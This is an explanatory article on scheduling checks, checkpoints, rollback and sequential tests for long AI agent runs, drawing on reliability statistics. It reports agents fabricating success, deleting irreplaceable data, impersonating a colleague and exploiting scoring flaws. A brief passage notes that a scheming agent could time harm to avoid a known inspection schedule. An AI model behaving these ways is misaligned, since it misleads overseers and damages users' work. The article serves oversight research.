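# Allocating a limited monitoring budget across the steps of long AI agent runs

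## Long agent runs and the cost of checking them

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a command line, a web browser or a company's chat system. It carries out a task by acting, reading the result and acting again until it stops. Some tasks take five actions, but fixing a fault in a large program can take a hundred or more, often with nobody watching. Whoever runs the agent has to decide when to check the work, and each check takes money, time or somebody's attention. Checking after every action can use more of these than the work itself, but someone who checks only the finished product may find that an early mistake spoiled everything after it.

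Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Should Users Check?* that engineers who schedule inspections of railway track and factory machinery face much the same trade-off. Much of the mathematics for monitoring agents comes from that field and from statistics, though some of its assumptions don't hold for agents.

A *run*, which many researchers call a "trajectory", is the whole sequence of actions an agent takes on one task and the results it observes. A *step* is one action and the observation that follows it. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, collected 2,518 runs from three standard sets of test tasks. Runs averaged 28 steps in software repair, 33 in terminal work and 10 in bioinformatics, and the longest had 200 steps.

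### How later steps inherit a mistake

In a hypothetical case, a company asks a coding agent to correct a rounding error in its billing software. The agent reads a dozen files and at step 9 wrongly concludes that the database stores prices in dollars rather than cents. It edits four modules on that basis, writes and runs new tests, which pass because they rest on the same mistake, and deploys the result. Every step after the ninth may be competent apart from its reliance on that mistake.

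Real runs go wrong in the same way. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which an agent had to build a website inside an existing code repository. At step 2, its command to move into the repository's directory failed without printing anything, and the agent carried on as if it had worked. It wrote every page in the wrong place. The first error message came at step 23, when the agent tried to save the site to the repository and got an error saying there was no repository there.

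That gap is wider than usual, but errors often go several steps without a visible sign. Across 1,184 failed runs on Terminal-Bench, a collection of command-line tasks, the median run lasted 27 steps. Annotators judged in hindsight which error was responsible for each failure. This decisive error came at a median of step 7, and the first visible sign of trouble came at around step 16. The runs date from May 2025 onward and the models behind them are no longer the strongest, so the failure rates are more out of date than the delay.

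Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, found something similar in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. Following classical engineering, they call a candidate cause a *fault*, a deviation in the state of the work an *error*, and a breach of the task's requirements a *failure*. In the larger of their two collections, the median fault entered 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of all 95 runs, the record contained evidence that contradicted the error before the failure occurred, and in most of those runs no agent acted on it. A language model made these annotations and no human checked a sample of them, but they suggest that a mid-run check would often have had evidence of an error to find.

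The *per-step error rate* is the probability that a step goes wrong, given that all earlier steps were right. An *absorbing error* keeps the run wrong until someone detects and repairs it. Real errors are only partly absorbing. Rahman and colleagues found that in software engineering, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. Software agents still solved the task in 72% of the runs in which they had made a mistake, because failing tests led them to correct it. Computer-use agents solved the task in 19% of such runs. Treating errors as absorbing is therefore too pessimistic where the environment gives good feedback, but close to accurate where it doesn't.

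### What a check is, and how it can fail

A *verifier* is anything that judges a step or a *segment* (a series of consecutive steps). It may be a short program, a test suite, another model or a person. A *check* is one use of a verifier. In the website run, a one-line command that prints the current directory would have served as a verifier after step 2, using almost no compute.

A *checkpoint* is a point where a verifier examines the work so far and the system saves it if it passes. *Rollback* means returning to the last accepted checkpoint and redoing what came after. Checkpoints limit how much work one error can ruin.

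A verifier can reject sound work, which is a *false alarm*, or accept bad work, which is a *miss*. Its *false alarm rate* is the share of sound runs or steps that it flags, and its *detection rate*, which statisticians call power, is the share of bad ones that it flags. After a false alarm, the agent redoes work that was fine. After a miss, the system may save the error in an accepted checkpoint, and later rollbacks to that checkpoint will restore it.

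Misses were a bigger problem than false alarms in at least one experiment. Zhao, Li and colleagues gave a separate model the opening part of a run and asked whether the run was already beyond recovery. Even when given the task's requirements, the monitor flagged only 28.8% of the cases where it was. Its false alarm rate on early portions of successful runs was 2 to 3%. Rahman and colleagues tried six strong models as judges and found that some flagged too many sound runs, while others overlooked real failures.

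Rollback can also fail even when the verifier is right, because the agent may meet the same fault on its next attempt. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the fault would have sufficed in 35 of their 95 runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so a restored agent would have run into it again. They did not rerun the agents to confirm these judgments.

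### What a budget counts

The *monitoring budget* is the limit on checks. People count it in several currencies.

The simplest unit is the model call, one request to a language model. *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure* (2026) treats calls to the verifier as the main extra cost and tries to minimize them. But calls differ in size, so other papers count *tokens*, the fragments of text that models read and write and that providers usually bill for. *Spend Less, Reason Better* (2026) limits both an agent's tool calls and its output tokens, and either budget can run out first.

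A third drawback of checking is delay. *VeriHarness* (2026) describes a system that checks long pieces of work, such as reports, spreadsheets and software patches, through an investigation of many turns, which lengthens the task. That delay is tolerable for a report due tomorrow but would not be for an agent on the phone with a customer.

The reviewer's time is often the scarcest resource. Zhou and colleagues watched eight people supervise agents and found that most followed the same sequence: confirm whether the result looks right, diagnose where it went wrong, correct the agent, and wait while it redoes the rest. In a later trial with 48 participants, the researchers used a model of how long these steps take to place confirmations mid-task, and compared this with a single confirmation at the end. Mid-task confirmations reduced average completion time from about 265 seconds to 229, or by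 13.54%. People spent more time confirming but less on diagnosis and redoing. However, waiting for the agent took up 78% of the total time, so a shorter run may not reduce the attention required by the same proportion.

The best monitoring plan can depend on which resource it is meant to save. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that three verifiers could judge the same segment of the billing repair. A test suite takes ten minutes and no tokens, a model takes twenty seconds and 30,000 tokens, and an engineer takes three minutes of reading. With a tight token budget and no deadline, the test suite should run after every segment. With a deadline in an hour, the model is the better choice. If the engineer's attention is scarce, the best plan may be to let the agent redo much of the work, since that uses tokens and adds delay but takes hardly any of the engineer's time. No plan uses the least of every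 resource, so picking a single best plan requires first deciding how much weight to give each one.

Studies often don't report the overhead of monitoring. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies and compared six systems that monitor agents or block their actions. Only one of the six had a reported overhead, given in milliseconds per rule, and none of the studies reported how much longer the whole task took.

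### Four separate decisions

"How much monitoring?" runs together four decisions that call for different methods.

One decision is whether to stop the run. Evidence accumulates as the agent works and may eventually justify ending the run or calling a person. Stopping a failed run early can save considerable work. Only 18% of the failed runs that Zhao, Li and colleagues studied ended soon after they became unrecoverable, and agents that kept repairing the wrong problem went on for a median of 21 more steps.

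Another decision is how far apart to space the checks. An operator can make it before the run starts, using the per-step error rate, the cost of a check and the cost of redoing work.

The choice of which step to check now depends on what the agent is doing. Reading a file and deploying to customers are both single steps, but a mistake in deployment does far more harm.

The last choice is which verifier to use. A cheap verifier that misses half of all errors can be better value than an expensive one that misses few, depending on how often it runs and how much harm a missed error does.

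Getting one of these right doesn't guarantee that the others are right. For example, checking every twenty steps may work very well for ordinary mistakes but still be too late to prevent a deletion at step 33.

### Actions that cannot be taken back

That deletion can't be rolled back at all. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts an agent's actions into four classes. *Idempotent* actions, as the paper uses the term, leave the world as it was, like reading a file. *Reversible* actions have an exact inverse, such as deleting a file the agent has just created. *Compensable* actions have no exact inverse but can be remedied, for example by sending a correction after a mistaken email or cancelling a ticket for a fee. *Irreversible* actions, such as settling a payment or deleting the only copy of some data, have no practical remedy. A system can always cut the agent's context, the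 text it works from, back to an earlier point, but it can only partly restore the outside world and can't recover the tokens and hours already used.

In one run that Rahman and colleagues examined, an agent ran out of disk space while building a project and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The benchmark scored the run as solved. Across all the runs they audited, they found 65 unsafe actions, three quarters of them irreversible.

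The harm can be mundane. Wang and colleagues describe a run in a simulated company where an agent needed information from a colleague named Alex Turner. The agent renamed the account it was logged in with to "Alex Turner", sent its question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Restoring the agent's memory would not have undone the name change.

Deployed tools have the same gap. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, the rewind feature undoes the agent's direct edits to files but not changes made through shell commands. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works. A check on an irreversible step is therefore useful only if it happens before the agent acts.

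### Honest error and deliberate misbehaviour

An agent makes an honest error when it tries to do the task and gets something wrong. Where these errors occur does not depend on which steps are checked, so they can be treated as random events with a rate. An agent that misbehaves deliberately might save its harmful action for a step that nobody will check. It could exploit a known inspection schedule, and the average error rate is a poor guide to the risk. Monitoring for deliberate misbehavior therefore needs different reasoning. One way to do such monitoring is with a *trusted monitor*, a model believed not to scheme that scores a less trusted agent's actions.

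Some behaviour falls between the two. Zhao, Li and colleagues found that agents fabricated success in 26% of failed runs, claiming results or completion on fake evidence, and that 84% of these fabrications began at or after the point of no recovery. This looks more like a bad way of ending a run that has already failed than a plan to do harm. Either way, the verifier should inspect the files and test results directly, because the agent's account of them may be false.

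### A running example

A simplified case helps in comparing the rules. An agent has a 200-step task. If all earlier steps are right, each step has a 1% chance of an error, and every error is absorbing. A verifier can check a whole segment with as much work as four of the agent's steps. If it rejects the segment, the agent rolls back to the last accepted checkpoint and redoes the segment. At first, we assume that the verifier never errs, every action is reversible and rolling back takes no work.

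In *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) analyse a chain of steps in which an undetected error persists to the end. They tested their predictions with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on chains of 16 arithmetic steps, with a measured error rate of about 4.9% per step and segment checks counted as 1, 4 and 16 model calls. The example here follows their design but has a longer chain and a more reliable agent. It assumes a constant error rate of 1% per step for simplicity, although the rate of wrong answers varied sharply from point to point even on their uniform arithmetic chains.

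The two obvious plans, checking after every step and checking only at the end, are both poor. The first adds the equivalent of 800 steps to a 200-step task. The second adds the equivalent of just four, but only about 13% of attempts would get through all 200 steps without an error, and the rest would have to start again from step 1.

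## How per-step errors limit task length

The 13% in the running example is a product of 200 probabilities. If each step has error rate e, the first step goes right with probability 1 − e. If it does, the second also goes right with probability 1 − e, so both go right with probability (1 − e)², and all n steps go right with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. For 200 steps at a 1% error rate, this is 0.99²⁰⁰, or 13.4%. Halving the error rate would raise this to 37%.

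Rearranging the formula gives the number of steps an agent can complete with a chosen probability s: n = ln(s) / ln(1 − e). Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) derive this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* and apply it to benchmarks. An agent that improves from 99% to 99.5% accuracy per step gains only half a percentage point on a test of single steps, but it can complete tasks about twice as long with the same probability of success.

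| Chance of an error-free run | Steps possible at a 1% error rate | Error rate needed for 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 69 | 0.35% |
| 80% | 22 | 0.11% |
| 90% | 10 | 0.05% |
| 99% | 1 | 0.005% |

The formula also gives a rough estimate of how much a check saves. Suppose a verifier examines the run after step 100. There is a 37% chance that everything has gone right so far. In the other 63% of cases, the check stops the agent from running another 100 steps on work that is already wrong. The check therefore saves an average of 63 steps and uses the equivalent of four.

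All this assumes that the error rate is constant, that errors are independent and that the agent never repairs one. None of these assumptions fully holds for real agents, which changes how useful a check is and where it should be placed.

### Time horizons

The best-known measurements of how success falls with task length come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the *time horizon*, which is the length of task an agent completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The paper used 170 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

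METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then has an agent attempt each task, currently six times, and fits a curve for the chance of success against the logarithm of the human time. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. It measures how hard a task the agent can manage and is a poor guide to how long the agent itself works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents typically finish several times faster than people, partly because they take fewer actions.

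Horizons have grown quickly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in early 2025, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, and GPT-5 reached about 2 hours 17 minutes that summer. In January 2026, METR (2026) moved to a larger suite of 228 tasks and estimated that horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023. Soon afterwards, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was estimated at about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, doesn't take that number literally. The estimate's 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the suite had few very long tasks and the model was close to saturating it.

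Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported METR's newest measurements on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), citing the news site The Information, gives the main result in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*: GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and this task length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

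### The half-life hypothesis

In survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last, the *hazard* is the chance of failing in the next moment, given no failure so far. If the hazard is constant, the share of survivors decays exponentially, as with radioactive atoms, and therefore has a half-life. In the running example the half-life is 69 steps, so half of all runs fail within the first 69 steps, half of the rest fail within the next 69, and so on.

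Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that METR's agents behave in roughly this way, with a constant risk of failure for each minute that a human would need. An agent's 50% horizon is then its half-life, which determines all its other horizons. If an agent has an 80% chance of completing each of three equal stretches of work, it has a 0.8³, or 51%, chance of completing all three, so its 80% horizon is about a third of its 50% horizon (ln(0.8) / ln(0.5) ≈ 0.322). The 90% horizon is about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth.

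For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 80% horizon was 15 minutes, or 0.25 of the 50% horizon. Ord considered that close enough to the constant-hazard prediction, given the noise. More recent figures are further from it. METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, which Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* summarises, put the best public models at about 12 hours for 50% success and 1.5 hours for 80%, where a constant hazard would have given nearly four hours.

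Ord had already given up the hypothesis by then. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), he accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton that fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, exp(−(t/c)ᵏ), where t is the task length, c sets the scale, and k determines how the hazard changes. The hazard is constant at k = 1, rises as the task goes on if k is above 1, and falls if k is below 1. The fitted k was below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans. With k = 0.6, the 80% horizon is 0.15 of the 50% horizon, or 1.8 hours for a model with a 12-hour 50% horizon, which is much closer to METR's figure.

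The data can't settle which curve to use for high reliability. METR's log-logistic curve fits slightly better than the Weibull, but its 99% horizon, the task length at which an agent succeeds 99% of the time, is twenty times longer. Neither curve can therefore give a safe task length for that success rate.

### Falling risk or a mixture of tasks

The overall hazard can fall at later steps even when no individual run gets safer, because runs on harder tasks tend to fail earlier, leaving mostly easier tasks. If the hazard fell within each run, most checks would belong near the start, but a falling overall hazard doesn't show that individual runs get safer.

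Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with an error rate of 0.2% per step, and half are hard, with a rate of 1.8%, so the average is still 1%. After 100 steps, 82% of runs on easy tasks are still correct, compared with 16% on hard ones. Most of the surviving runs are therefore on easy tasks, and the average error rate across all surviving runs is slightly under 0.5% per step. Over 200 steps, 35% of runs succeed, whereas a uniform rate of 1% would give 13%.

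Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to the original essay, and Ruiqi Zhao made it precise in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026). If the 80% horizon on METR's curve is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, a mixture of tasks with constant hazards can reproduce the curve exactly, and so can a mixture in which the hazard rises within every task. The curve alone can't distinguish between these cases, however many tasks METR adds.

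METR's results for GPT-5 are good evidence that tasks differ in this way. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, a range that includes the model's horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each task were a coin toss, six attempts at it would rarely all have the same result.

Repeated attempts at the same task also help to separate the explanations. If all tasks of a given length were equally hard, the probability that two runs both succeed would be the square of the single-run probability. If each task were either always or never solvable, it would equal the single-run probability. Zhao estimated how the hazard changes within a task from where METR's data fall between these extremes. In the main analyses, Zhao found no significant evidence that the hazard falls. For several of the strongest models,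 the results suggested that it rises, although this depended on which tasks Zhao included.

Even that method assumes that the opening steps of a long task are no harder than the same steps in a short one. Zhao tested this by giving Qwen3-8B, a small open model, 100 problems that each required a chain of simple arithmetic. Each problem had a 48-step version and a 24-step version identical to its first half, and the model attempted each version eight times. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, but in only 573 of 800 when another 24 followed. The success rate of gpt-oss-20b, a larger open model, fell further on the shared steps, by 31.5 percentage points, when Zhao doubled its task from 48 steps to 96.

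Much of the difference seems to come from the longer lists of numbers in the longer task's prompt. These added only 144 tokens for Qwen3-8B but accounted for most of the effect on that model and about half on the other. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct value at step 24 and asked for steps 25 to 48 as a new task, the error rate went back to about what it was on the short version.

These are small models doing arithmetic without tools, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a coding agent. If coding agents show a similar effect, a checkpoint is useful even when it finds no error, because the agent can resume from verified work with a shorter context and make fewer mistakes afterwards.

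When tasks vary in difficulty, a passed check is evidence that the task is one of the easier ones. In the example with two kinds of task, a run that passes a perfect check at step 100 has an 83% chance of being on an easy task, up from 50% at the start, so the operator can reasonably leave a longer gap before the next check. On a task known to be hard, the checks should be closer together from the beginning.

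### Errors that come in clusters

Errors after the first one don't affect the chance of an error-free run, but counting them in the error rate can distort an estimate of that chance. The software agents that Rahman and colleagues studied had error rates of 3.0% after a correct step and 40.4% after a wrong one. If those rates held, 4.8% of all steps would eventually be wrong. Using 4.8% in the formula gives a 25% chance that a 28-step run is error-free, while the correct rate, 3.0%, gives 43%.

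Sinha and colleagues studied why errors cluster, using a task simple enough to rule out bad planning. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word. On every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Most models got the first turn right almost every time. But when they had to answer without reasoning first, even the best of the smaller models, Qwen3-32B, fell below a 50% chance of having made no errors within 15 turns. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, that chance would have taken 69 turns to fall that low.

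The researchers then replaced some of the model's earlier answers in the record with wrong ones. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the model was on turn 100. Models with over 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect on that turn when the record had no errors, but they too got worse as errors were added. Sinha and colleagues call this *self-conditioning*. A model trained to predict likely text may continue a record full of mistakes with more mistakes.

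Versions of Qwen3 that reason before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Reasoning models could also complete many more steps in a single turn. With at least 80% accuracy, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Under the compounding formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error in 10,000 steps. These results date from September 2025. METR's time horizons have since risen from about two hours for GPT-5 to about a working week, so current models would probably do far better on this test.

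Clustering makes errors easier for the operator to notice, since a check of the last few steps may find several. It also means that rollback should remove the failed attempt from the agent's context as well as from its files. Sinha and colleagues found that, in non-reasoning models, removing the earlier history reduced self-conditioning, while telling the model to verify its own answers did not fully eliminate it.

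### Splitting a task and voting on each step

One way to keep errors from compounding is to make every step almost perfect. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, did this for the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The 20-disk version takes just over a million moves. Models that attempted the puzzle in one go made a mistake after a few hundred moves at most.

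The system gives each move to a fresh model call, which sees only what it needs for that move. It keeps asking for answers until one is k votes ahead of any other. It also discards badly formatted answers, on the theory that a model that gets the format wrong may be confused about the move as well. If each vote is right with probability p, then in the worst case, where all the wrong votes agree, the right move wins with probability pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

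With p = 0.99 and a lead of three votes, the error rate per step drops from 1% to about one in a million, and each step takes slightly more than three calls. The chance of finishing the million moves without a mistake would still be only one in three. A lead of four raises it to 99%. The system completed the puzzle without an error, using fairly small models that did not reason before answering.

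On the 200-step running example, a lead of three would cut the chance of failure to about 0.02% and add roughly 400 model calls, half the compute needed to check every step. However, the votes have to be independent. If the wording of a step misleads the model so that it is right only 40% of the time, voting with a lead of three lowers that to 23%. On a step like that, a check by another method, such as running a test, helps much more than another vote from the same model.

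Unlike most agent tasks, the puzzle also has one right move at each point, so the system can count identical answers, and proposing a move changes nothing in the world. An agent repairing billing software might write the same correction in many acceptable ways. Voting could still work for narrow decisions, such as whether the database stores dollars or cents.

### Agents that repair their own mistakes

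The compounding formula differs most from the behaviour of current software agents in that it ignores recovery from mistakes. At an error rate of 3.0% per step, it gives a 28-step run a 43% chance of success. If agents rescue 72% of the runs that contain a mistake, as Rahman and colleagues' software agents did, the chance rises to about 84%.

Models were already getting better at recovering from mistakes in early 2025. Kwa, West and colleagues read 63 failed runs and noticed that newer models were much more likely to adapt after a mistake, while GPT-4 tended to repeat an action that had not worked. The newer models still struggled in environments that gave no clear feedback. The low recovery rate of the computer-use agents that Rahman and colleagues studied fits that pattern.

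People may recover from errors better than agents do. On METR's tasks, the human success rate was about 50% on tasks of an hour and a half and still above 20% on tasks of 12 hours, where a constant hazard rate would leave less than 1%. Ord suggested that humans might be better at correcting earlier failures. But the figures combine people of different abilities, which would make success decline more slowly with task length even if nobody corrected errors.

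Self-repair lowers the value of a check, because the agent would have fixed some of the errors itself. In the running example, the check after step 100 saves 63 steps on average when errors are absorbing. If the agent eventually repairs 72% of its errors unaided, the saving falls to about 18 steps. If it repairs 19%, the share for computer-use agents, the saving is about 51 steps. Both savings still exceed the four steps that the check takes, but the verifier's own mistakes could much more easily cancel out the smaller one.

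A verifier adds little by rerunning tests that the agent already runs after each edit, because the agent has already found most of the errors those tests would reveal. The remaining errors are ones the tests don't cover, such as the mistaken price unit in the billing example. A more useful check would compare the code with a real invoice.

### Why a horizon does not give an error rate

Calculating a per-step error rate from METR's figures requires knowing how many steps the agent takes, which depends on the agent and its tools. METR instead measures tasks in human time. For a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the formula gives an error rate of 0.17% per step if the agent needs 400 steps for a 40-hour task, and a tenth of that if it needs 4,000.

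Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. An error rate calculated from the first increase would be wrong for the second.

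The human times are uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. METR's data are therefore a better guide to how fast agents are improving than to how often a particular agent goes wrong.

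METR's scores also reflect only how each run ended. A run with five repaired errors counts the same as a flawless one, so a per-step error rate calculated from the scores would include only the errors that the agent never fixed. According to Metavert, METR's reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks of more than eight hours to be illegitimate, for instance because the agent had exploited a flaw in the scoring.

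Finally, an agent may do much worse on an organisation's own work than on a benchmark. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared the 80% horizons that OpenAI and Google measured on internal work with estimates extrapolated from METR's benchmark. The estimates were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. An operator who used the benchmark to decide how often to check an agent would check far too rarely.

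A better approach is to measure the error rate on the tasks the agent will do, as Zhao, Guo and colleagues did for GPT-6 Astra on their arithmetic chains. Ruiqi Zhao recommends that benchmarks record whether each run is still correct at one or more points fixed in advance, and an operator can do the same. If a share q of runs is still correct after m steps, the average error rate per step is 1 − q^(1/m). The tasks should be of realistic length. In Zhao's first experiment, the same model on the same 24 steps had an average error rate of 0.6% when those steps were the whole task and 1.4% when they were the first half of a 48-step task.

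## Sequential tests that decide when to stop a run

An error rate measured over many runs shows how often an agent goes wrong, but not whether it has gone wrong in the current run. To find that out, the operator has to check the run in progress, and a single check is rarely conclusive. A *sequential test* combines the results of checks as they arrive. After each result, the operator either reaches a verdict or uses more of the monitoring budget on another check.

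According to QuantEcon's online lecture *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman*, the theory of sequential tests grew out of a US Navy captain's complaint during the Second World War. When the Navy's statisticians compared two projectile designs, they fixed the number of test firings in advance, at perhaps a thousand. Captain Garret Schuyler objected that an experienced officer could often see the answer after a few hundred. The economists Milton Friedman and Allen Wallis made some progress before taking the problem to the statistician Abraham Wald, who solved it.

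### Adding up the evidence

Wald's *sequential probability ratio test* (SPRT) is a way to choose between two hypotheses, here that a run is sound and that it is bad. Suppose a verifier flags 2% of the steps in a sound run and 20% of those in a bad one, where most steps look fine on their own.

A flag is ten times as probable in a bad run as in a sound one, so its likelihood ratio is 10. A pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.80/0.98, or about 0.82. If the checks are independent, the likelihood ratio for the whole series is the product of their ratios. Adding logarithms is easier than multiplying ratios. Each flag adds ln(10) = 2.303 to the total, and each pass subtracts 0.203.

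The operator chooses a target false alarm rate, a, and a target miss rate, b. The test stops the run as bad when the total reaches ln((1 − b)/a), clears it as sound when the total falls to ln(b/(1 − a)), and otherwise continues to another check. With both targets at 5%, the thresholds are about +2.944 and −2.944, which correspond to odds of 19 to 1 in either direction.

The upper threshold is a likelihood ratio, B, that limits the false alarm rate, which is the chance of stopping a sound run. Any series of results that reaches this threshold is at least B times as probable in a bad run as in a sound one, so the chance of stopping a bad run must be at least B times the chance of stopping a sound run. Since the chance of stopping a bad run can't exceed 1, the false alarm rate can't exceed 1/B, which is 5.3% when B is 19. The same argument with the hypotheses swapped gives the lower threshold.

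In this example, fifteen straight passes bring the total to −3.04 and clear the run. Two flags within the first ten checks stop the run. If the verifier flags one step, it must pass 26 others before the test clears the run.

### How many checks the test needs

Wald estimated the average number of checks in a run by dividing the average final total by the average change per check. In a sound run, the total changes by an average of 0.02 × 2.303 − 0.98 × 0.203 = −0.153 per check. It should end near −2.944 in 95% of sound runs and near +2.944 in the other 5%, for an average of −2.65, which gives about 17 checks. In a bad run, the average change is +0.298 per check and the average final total is +2.65, which gives about 9 checks.

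These estimates are too low because they assume that the total lands exactly on a threshold. One flag moves it by 2.303, so it usually jumps well past the upper one. Adding up the probabilities of all possible sequences of flags and passes gives more accurate figures:

| Test | False alarm rate | Miss rate | Average checks, sound run | Average checks, bad run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPRT, Wald's approximation | 5% | 5% | 17 | 9 |
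| SPRT, calculated in full | 2.3% | 4.7% | 19 | 12 |
| Fixed test: 30 checks, bad if 3 or more flags | 2.2% | 4.4% | 30 | 30 |

A test with a fixed number of checks needs at least 30 to keep both error rates at or below 5%. The sequential probability ratio test (SPRT) has almost the same error rates but uses about a third fewer checks on a sound run and 60% fewer on a bad one. Its thresholds are cautious, so it runs some extra checks and both error rates come out below their targets. In a QuantEcon simulation with targets of 5% and 10%, the actual rates were 1.2% and 2.2%.

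Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that any test with error rates no higher than an SPRT's needs at least as many checks on average, whichever hypothesis is true. Such a test can't average fewer checks than the SPRT on bad runs, even if it uses more on sound ones. A set of MIT course notes, *The sequential probability ratio test* (2003), calls this property "unexpectedly strong".

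The theorem requires observations to be independent and follow the same distribution throughout the run, and each hypothesis must specify that distribution completely. A hypothesis must therefore give an exact rate, such as "checks flag 20% of steps", rather than a range, such as "checks flag more than 2% of steps". If checks actually flag about 8% of the steps in some run, the evidence from flags and passes cancels out on average, and the SPRT is about equally likely to accept either hypothesis. The theorem also concerns averages and assumes that the operator can always run another check, so it doesn't show how to ration a fixed number of checks.

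### The same rule from prices

A 5% error rate is a convention, and an operator may find it easier to say what a mistake would cost. QuantEcon's *A Bayesian Formulation of Friedman and Wald’s Problem* derives the SPRT from such costs. Let π be the current probability that the run is bad, c the price of a check, M the loss from clearing a bad run and F the loss from stopping a sound one. The operator has three options:

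- Clear the run, with an expected loss of πM.
- Stop the run, with an expected loss of (1 − π)F.
- Buy another check, at a price of c plus whatever loss remains after seeing the result.

If J(π) is the smallest expected loss any policy can achieve from belief π, then J(π) = min{πM, (1 − π)F, c + E[J(π′)]}, where π′ is the belief after the next check. This is a *Bellman equation*, which splits a series of decisions into the present choice and the value of choosing well afterwards.

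Suppose clearing a bad run and stopping a sound one each waste 100 steps of work, and a check uses as much work as four steps. If π is 50%, deciding immediately has an expected loss of 50 steps. If the operator first runs one check, then stops the run on a flag or clears it on a pass, the expected loss falls to 41 steps (1 from false alarms and 40 from misses). Including the work used by the check brings the total to 45, so the check is worth running. If π is only 10%, clearing the run immediately has an expected loss of 10 steps, while running one check first raises the total to about 14.

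The best policy always has two thresholds on π. When the operator is certain either way, a verdict has no expected loss and a check still adds c to the loss, so checking isn't worthwhile at the extremes. The expected loss from each verdict is a straight line in π, and the expected loss from checking is a concave curve. Together, these facts mean that the beliefs at which a check is worthwhile form a single interval. If c is at least MF/(M + F), or 50 steps in this example, the interval is empty and the operator should never check.

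This policy is equivalent to Wald's. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the run is bad equal the odds before any checks multiplied by the likelihood ratio, so a threshold on π is also a threshold on the likelihood ratio. Wald and Wolfowitz showed the converse, that every SPRT minimizes the expected total penalty for some choice of penalties for checks and errors. They used this to prove that no test with equal or lower error rates needs fewer checks on average.

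Setting the thresholds from prices also accounts for how common bad runs are, while setting them from error rates does not. At the upper threshold of +2.944, a run is 95% likely to be bad if half of all runs are bad, but only 68% if one run in ten is. An operator with a reliable agent and expensive restarts should therefore require more evidence before stopping a run.

### Why step scores are not independent

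When a verifier scores an agent's latest step, it usually reads the whole record so far, so consecutive scores rely on mostly the same evidence. Suppose a coding agent makes an unusual but correct design choice at step 5 and the verifier wrongly flags it as an error. It may well flag steps 6, 7 and 8 for the same reason. The SPRT multiplies the odds by ten for each flag, even though the later flags add almost no new evidence. In the example above, two such flags in quick succession would stop a sound run.

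In *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, Morandi (2026) simulated the effect of correlated scores with both error targets at 5%. With independent scores, the actual error rates were 1.5% and 1.7%. They rose to 4.4% and 4.8% when successive scores had a correlation of 0.41, and to 6.5% and 7.2% at a correlation of 0.6. Moderate correlation used up most of the safety margin that overshoot had provided, and stronger correlation pushed the error rates above their targets. The correlation in this simulation fades from one round to the next. A misjudgement that lasts for the rest of the run would raise the error rates more.

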